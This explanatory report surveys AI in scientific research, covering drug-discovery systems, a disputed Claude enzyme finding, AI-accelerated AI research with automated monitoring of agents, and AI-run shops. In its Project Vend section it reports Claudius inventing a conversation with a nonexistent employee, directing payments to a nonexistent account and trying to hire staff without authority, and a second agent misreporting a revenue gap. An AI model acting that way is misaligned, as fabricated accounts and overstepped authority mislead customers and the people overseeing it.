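To learn whether a drug slows a disease, laboratory scientists have to try it on cells, then usually on animals, and finally on patients, in the clinical trials that a new medicine must pass. They have nothing like Lean, which can reject a wrong proof in minutes. In a typical project, researchers form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it and analyze the data, and then other researchers try to get the same result. AI has made the most progress on forming hypotheses, designing experiments and analyzing data, which can all be done on a computer.

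### Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. A scientist gives it a goal in plain language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia. Several copies of Google's Gemini model do different jobs. One searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and another checks whether they are sound and new. A third runs a tournament, staging debates between pairs of hypotheses and picking the winners. A fourth rewrites the best ones and enters the new versions in the tournament.

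Co-Scientist ranks the hypotheses by Elo rating, the system used in chess. In its standard form, a hypothesis rated d points above another has an expected chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose the longer it ran. But Gemini judged the debates, so the later hypotheses may have been more convincing to Gemini without being better. Gottweis and colleagues also asked the experts who had set 11 of the goals to rank the answers of four AI systems from first to fourth. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would be expected to give each system an average of 2.5.

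Laboratory tests are better evidence. Experts chose which proposals to pursue, and the researchers tested them on human cells.

| What Co-Scientist proposed | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against that leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
| Combinations of drugs that should be stronger together | 7 | 5 in one line of leukaemia cells, 3 in another, 2 in both |
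| Drug targets for liver scarring | 3 | 2 |

These results are hard to judge without knowing how many drugs picked by oncologists alone would have passed the same tests. Success in cells also doesn't mean that a drug will work in patients. Very low concentrations of binimetinib, an approved skin cancer drug, stopped leukaemia cells from growing, but in an earlier trial the drug had done little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which would need a new trial.

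KIRA6, the only success among the drugs without earlier evidence, has a similar weakness. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, a promising margin below the 180 nanomolar needed to do the same to non-leukaemia control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, and raising the dose to those levels would have harmed the control cells first.

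### FutureHouse's Robin

Robin, built by the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the ten in pairs, and the top-ranked one involved the cells that support the retina, which swallow waste from the light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make the support cells swallow more.

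After reviewing about 400 papers on that subject, Robin proposed 30 drugs and ranked them in another tournament. The scientists tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, worked, and Robin recommended measuring how it changed gene activity in the cells. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the scientists tested ten of them. Ripasudil, which is approved for glaucoma in Japan, worked better than Y-27632.

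Robin's analysis software found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The analyst must decide which readings to discard as debris or dead cells, and these choices can change the result. Robin can run the same analysis ten times and look for a consensus, which reduces random variation but does not remove a mistake repeated in every run.

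Both analyses found that ripasudil helped, though only in cells in a dish. Robin's literature search had already turned up a paper in which Y-27632 improved swallowing by the same kind of cell. Robin's contribution was to connect that finding to a disease for which, according to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed such drugs on these grounds. This is useful, since drug repurposing has often been delayed for years because nobody had put two published facts together.

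Robin's successor, Kosmos, can alternate between reading papers and analysing data for up to 12 hours. Its developers reported in late 2025 that independent scientists judged about 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate. Someone would therefore have to find and correct about one statement in five before relying on a report.

### Work at the bench

Robin writes outlines of experiments, which people have to turn into exact instructions and carry out. People also make decisions that the outlines don't cover. For example, Robin suggested feeding the retinal cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the scientists used fluorescent beads because those were available.

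Good advice alone does not make someone competent at laboratory work. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a physical laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 language models and others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five, too few to tell a modest benefit from none. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models, or about trained scientists, who already have the hands-on skill and may only need the advice.

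Robots could take over some of the physical work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* reports that AI agents have already planned and carried out chemical syntheses, from a stated objective to a written report. But in biology, Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, thinks robots are not close to managing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

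Robots could test many more drugs at once, but even perfect ones would have to wait for cells to respond to each drug. In the tests of leukaemia drug combinations, the researchers left each drug on the cells for 72 to 96 hours before measuring its separate effect.

### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that it said Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), also introduced the company's new biology laboratory. The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In some viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one of these enzymes lies beside a long row of regularly spaced DNA repeats. The row resembles one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

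Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge public database for interesting new reverse transcriptases. Over 21 hours, about 950 copies of Claude collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20. One copy noticed repeated sequences, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, notes that the enzyme was already known, so Claude's discovery was the arrangement around it.

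People did all the laboratory work, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. They began with data that another group published in 2022 and found that the repeats produce many short pieces of RNA. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw the short RNAs again. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* adds that the researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active or what the RNAs do. Any use in gene editing is therefore still speculative.

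Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and has studied them since. His group identified the RNAs over a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

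Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Mestre concedes he cannot show that anyone took his work. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

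Most of these statements could be true together. Claude's literature search could not have found Mestre's unpublished work, so Anthropic may have believed in good faith that the system was new. Dated drafts could show that Mestre found it first, but not whether Claude found it independently.

Yoon and colleagues report in Anthropic's paper on the discovery that transcripts of the search show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during those 21 hours, but they cannot establish what the model had learned in training or how much the scientists' expertise had narrowed the search beforehand. An expert made the decision to look at reverse transcriptases. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The lead author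 used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

Outside scientists could test part of this by giving the same instruction and database to another company's model that had never received Mestre's drafts. If that model also flagged the repeats, Claude's success could be explained without a leak. A miss would leave the question open, because the other model might be worse at reading DNA.

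Google has presented a similar coincidence as a success. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. Before publishing, they asked Co-Scientist to explain the spread. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was the same as theirs, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. Matching an unpublished result is impressive only if the system had no access to it and the question did not give it away. Here the people who framed the question already knew the answer, and two of the researchers are co-authors of Google's paper.

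The dispute also affects how far other scientists should trust the enzyme result. When two groups independently find the same thing, each result supports the other, much as a replication would. If Claude drew on Mestre's drafts, that support disappears. Even if Claude did not, both groups relied partly on the same 2022 data, so an error in the data could have affected both results.

### What happens to researchers

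AI is taking over some of the work that research students do. Finkelstein thinks it is best at long searches for something hard to find, where a student would get tired or bored, and that it does this "grunt work" well when experts direct it. Gustavo Sudre, a neuroscientist at King's College London, thinks it is a real change that Claude used its own judgement about what was interesting, but he does not think people's role in science is shrinking. He worries more that scientists will get lazy and stop asking whether a result means anything.

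For now, generating hypotheses faster could mean more laboratory work for people. Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin propose treatments for ten other diseases, and every proposal needs its own experiments. A laboratory that used to have one good idea a month and now has thirty must hire more people, buy robots or choose among the ideas. If it lets the AI choose, it has delegated part of its research agenda. Co-Scientist's tournament is a first step in that direction, because oncologists chose the first five leukaemia drugs from the 30 it had ranked highest. They could reject bad proposals, but they were unlikely to notice a good one ranked below the top 30.

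The quality of the ranking depends on what the AI can read. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind paywalls. It also has little access to failed experiments, which scientists often leave unpublished, so it may recommend an idea that several laboratories have already tried without success. Automated laboratories could help by recording every failure, if their owners were willing to share the records.

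Scientists may also become less willing to use the systems. Mestre is moving his projects from Claude to other companies' models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before entering unpublished results. Anthropic now supplies AI to biologists and competes with them for discoveries. A university can forbid its staff to read a rival's drafts and discipline anyone who does, but Anthropic's customers largely have to trust what the company tells them about what its models were trained on.

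### Drugs in clinical trials

The best-documented drug designed with AI is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule, and had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months. In a trial published in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo.

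Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety, so the benefit needs confirming in a larger trial. Getting from the candidate to this first published sign that the drug might work took more than four years, nearly three times as long as finding the candidate had taken.

Suppose a new medicine takes 12 years, with four spent on discovery and laboratory testing and eight on trials and approval, though real projects vary widely. If AI did the first part in a tenth of the time, the total would fall to 8.4 years. The medicine would arrive 3.6 years sooner, which would matter a great deal to patients, but the whole process would be only 1.4 times as fast. Even if discovery and laboratory testing were instant, it would be only 1.5 times as fast. Shortening trials and approval by 45% would save as much time as making discovery and laboratory testing ten times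 faster.

AI may be able to reduce the time trials spend on finding patients, preparing documents and waiting for decisions. It cannot do much about the time a disease takes to develop. Macular degeneration can take years to damage a patient's sight, so doctors testing ripasudil would have to follow patients long enough to see a difference. Repurposed drugs have a head start because doctors already know a lot about their safety, but researchers still have to show that the drugs work against the new disease.

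Faster discovery produces more drug candidates, and each one needs patients, doctors and money for its trials. The FDA has approved about 50 new drugs a year over the past decade. If companies found ten times as many candidates but could run no more trials than before, most would wait or be dropped.

AI might help more by picking better drug candidates than by finding them faster. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many medicines, even if each still spent eight years in trials. Cell experiments like those with Co-Scientist and Robin cannot establish such an improvement, because drugs that fail in trials have usually passed similar tests.

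## AI research inside AI companies

AI researchers do nearly all their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to respond to a drug or for patients to recover. Their results are also useful in more fields than those of most other scientists. A better way to train language models can help chemists, doctors and mathematicians, as well as the AI researchers themselves, who use the models to build the next ones. I. J. Good predicted that this feedback loop would lead to an intelligence explosion.

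### When the loop sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the feedback loop would speed up rather than fade out. The loop is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but people use that term for anything from AI that helps with research to AI that does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress gets faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Full automation would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if each new idea were much harder to find than the last.

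Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. The computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

x + yz > 1.

Here x is the percentage change in yearly improvement when efficiency is 1% higher and AI does no more of the research. A 1% rise in efficiency makes AI y% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability adds z% to the yearly improvement.

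The total has to exceed 1 because efficiency must improve by a larger amount each year to keep the same percentage growth. When efficiency rises by 1%, growth speeds up if the yearly improvement rises by 1.1% and slows down if it rises by 0.9%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, x is well below 1, so they have needed more and more researchers to keep growing steadily. AI research could avoid this constraint if AI supplied the extra researchers.

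### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so tripling efficiency again at the same speed seems to take three times the effort. For AI to supply all of that extra effort, each one-point gain on the index has to make research about 15% more productive, because seven such gains compound to nearly a tripling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

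The actual productivity gain has been about 9% a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, which is 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% a point would have made them nine times as productive.

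Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit, and people's time is only one of the things research needs. A 2025 trial found that AI actually slowed down experienced software developers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also warns that surveys like Anthropic's rarely get well-calibrated answers. (METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Cunningham works there.)

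The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of training, that efficiency grows tenfold a year. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI says the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points may be worth more than earlier ones. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for ruling out acceleration.

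### Computing power and experiments

Testing an idea for training a better model usually requires training one. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products. AI agents could propose ten times as many ideas without increasing the number of chips available to test them. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better judgement about which ideas to try could reduce the number of experiments, but researchers who tried to estimate how far skilled labour can replace experimental computing got inconclusive results.

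Some improvements also help only in very large training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A company might therefore have to wait for more chips before it could benefit from excellent new methods.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two stages of training each use half the computing and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Some stages are already close to their limits. For example, code that runs chips at 50% of their maximum speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows when the part that AI can't improve uses most of the computing.

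Better models can loosen these limits by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips. But new data centres take time to build, and local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and computers can automatically check performance on many of them. AI could therefore improve quickly at coding and mathematics while its ability to diagnose patients or run a company improved at the old pace. Faster AI research might also speed up progress in those other abilities, for instance if AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, but this is not guaranteed.

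### What "leads 26%" means

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

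According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records to find out which level applied to each kind of work. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys the solution by itself.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If they overrate Claude's contribution, both figures are too high, though a constant bias would not easily produce such a steep rise. Human raters could check for bias by rating a sample of the same records. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

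### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that a person in the research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

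The intern still needs human help. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's success rate therefore includes tasks that agents did not finish alone.

OpenAI says success rates on real research tasks generally rose between January and July. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads the results as flat. OpenAI's published figures can't settle the disagreement, because an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Some indirect evidence supports OpenAI's claim. Several teams that used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Fixing broken experiments is useful, but it is not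 the part of research that requires original ideas.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off with length. At t = h the chance is 50%. With b at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of four hours or less. A long horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failure on much shorter work.

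METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, a horizon of 320 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days from 2024 onward. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, its horizon depends on a few of the longest ones, so one more success or failure can change the result a lot. METR could add longer tasks, but it would need good estimates of how long people take to finish work that lasts weeks.

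### When AI does the whole project

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist to carry out a machine-learning study from the idea to the finished paper. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe submitting three of its papers to a workshop at a leading conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

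People had picked the three papers from a larger number that the system produced. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana thought none of the three was good enough for the conference itself. The accepted paper reported that a method had failed, which is a respectable result but wouldn't speed up AI research much. Still, the system dates from early 2025, and models have improved enormously since.

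In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a later model on more demanding work. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, and researchers may be overly critical of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the agents failed at the research even though they could do the engineering, so companies that measure progress mainly by how much code AI writes may overestimate how close they are to automating research.

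Six AI models made only small contributions to a task with a clear score, which should suit AI better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had found 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% took a skilled person about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. The AI models started from one of the latest records and could spend up to $10,000, enough at the human rate for a gain of about 4%.

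Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent like this to a robot that can pick apples from the low branches while people still have to climb for the rest. A company that puts agents to work on neglected code may see large gains at first, while easy improvements remain, and wrongly expect them to continue. Contestants had already found nearly all the available improvements to the NanoGPT code, so the test may understate what agents add to ordinary company code.

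### Whether progress has doubled

None of these tests directly measures how fast a company's models are improving. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also found no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

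METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over 11 weeks from mid-August to late October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. They gained as much on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

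Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found that growth in computing power did not explain it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one. That is close to a doubling but consistent with Anthropic's view that it had not yet seen one. The estimates are too rough to distinguish 1.7 from 2.

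METR also gave reasons to doubt its result. The benchmark tasks are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The assessment included models that Anthropic had not released, and Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone would leave room to argue that progress had not sped up. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's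 commercial interests, and they leave the public to trust METR's conclusion. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they do give it access to their models.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself probably did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true because, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company made its decision "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. METR thinks Anthropic may have been slow to reach a related conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed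 their early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The pace of progress could double and then hold steady if computing power or good ideas ran short, so a doubling alone wouldn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. To test for that, METR would need to see whether the next gain in capability adds more to research than the last one did.

### Jobs at Anthropic

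If AI displaces researchers, it should do so first at the companies that use it most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Over the same period, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic hired fewer beginners, since the number would have stayed the same if total hiring had tripled. Frontier AI companies did roughly double or triple their staff each year between 2023 and 2025, so AI has probably changed whom they hire more than how many people they hire.

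The remaining staff spend more of their time supervising. Agents spend about 80% of each session waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a step. Even employees outside the technical teams would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Engineers have the same problem with code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic could remove much of that delay by letting agents proceed without approval.

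### Who sets the priorities

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. They paused some training, for example, after the Hugging Face attack in July. Agents wrote far more code and analysis in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of their output. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

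People may not keep making the main decisions in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made by Claude and human researchers during AI research. Claude models from 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The comparison covered decisions within a project, not decisions about which projects to fund. But managers who know that the model usually chooses better have less and less reason to overrule it.

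Anthropic also relies on AI to monitor most of what its agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and a person saw around 50 of those.

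## AI put in charge of a business

The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic work on projects that people have chosen and paid for, whereas a business manager has to decide what is worth paying for. Most of the job is allocating money, setting prices, hiring and supervising people, negotiating with suppliers and customers, and answering for the results. Programs have done parts of it for decades, such as setting airline fares. Since 2025, a start-up called Andon Labs has given AI nearly the whole job, but only in very small businesses.

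Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, believe AI-run businesses are coming whether or not anyone tests them beforehand. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather go first and monitor every interaction.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

The first real business was a small fridge with some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers on Slack and searched the web for suppliers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real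 messages.

Claudius lost money. It found suppliers quickly but often quoted prices without checking costs. Its biggest loss came from metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

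On 31 March 2025 it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

In December Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) described a better-run business. Claudius ran on newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and could always see what each item had cost. It also had customer records, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. The business was still tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put total sales across its seven machines at just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

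One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive helped much less. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Because Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, it shared many of its blind spots. Companies that plan to have one AI check another would face the same problem.

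People still had to intervene from time to time. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is less than California's minimum wage, even though it had no authority to hire anyone. It also couldn't pay for stock without going through a person, so it never fully controlled the shop's money.

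Many of Claudius's customers were trying to trick it, which made the test harder than work in an ordinary office. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked their own machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But any large business attracts people who make money by finding such weaknesses, including fraudsters and professional buyers.

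### A gift shop and a café

In spring 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Andon Café in Stockholm. An agent called Luna, based on Claude, manages the shop, and Mona, based on Google's Gemini, manages the café. In each business a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and messages from customers, according to Fortune (2026). Luna and Mona have wider powers than Claudius had.

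| Part of the job | Luna, Andon Market | Mona, Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating money | $100,000 and a company card, but people approve large purchases | About $21,000, most of it spent in the first weeks |
| Setting prices | Sets prices and opening hours | Sets the menu and prices |
| Hiring | Advertises, interviews and picks staff | Advertises, interviews and picks staff |
| Supervising | Uses Slack and security cameras | Uses Slack, often outside working hours |
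| Negotiating | Finds painters and instructs them by phone | Arranges electricity, internet and bakery deliveries |
| Answering for results | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

Neither business has been a commercial success. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which relays a report by *Time*. That is about $7,800 a month, slightly more than the $7,500 rent. At that rate the money would run out after about 13 months of a three-year lease. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

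The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, when it was a novelty. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that much of its early spending went on one-off set-up costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them running Mona cost at least as much as the day's sales. Ten purchases a day would not pay a human manager either, so this doesn't show that AI management is too expensive for a busier café. The low sales do suggest that Mona is bad at finding customers. One visitor walked past the poorly marked entrance twice, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026).

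Mona handled a lot of the paperwork well, including permits for serving food and for outdoor seating, but it was much worse at buying supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs thinks Mona reorders things because records of old orders drop out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Better record-keeping software might fix that, but missing records don't explain why Mona ordered eggs that the café couldn't cook on a stove.

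### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company called it the first known case of an AI boss firing a person, but the logs show that people did much of the deciding.

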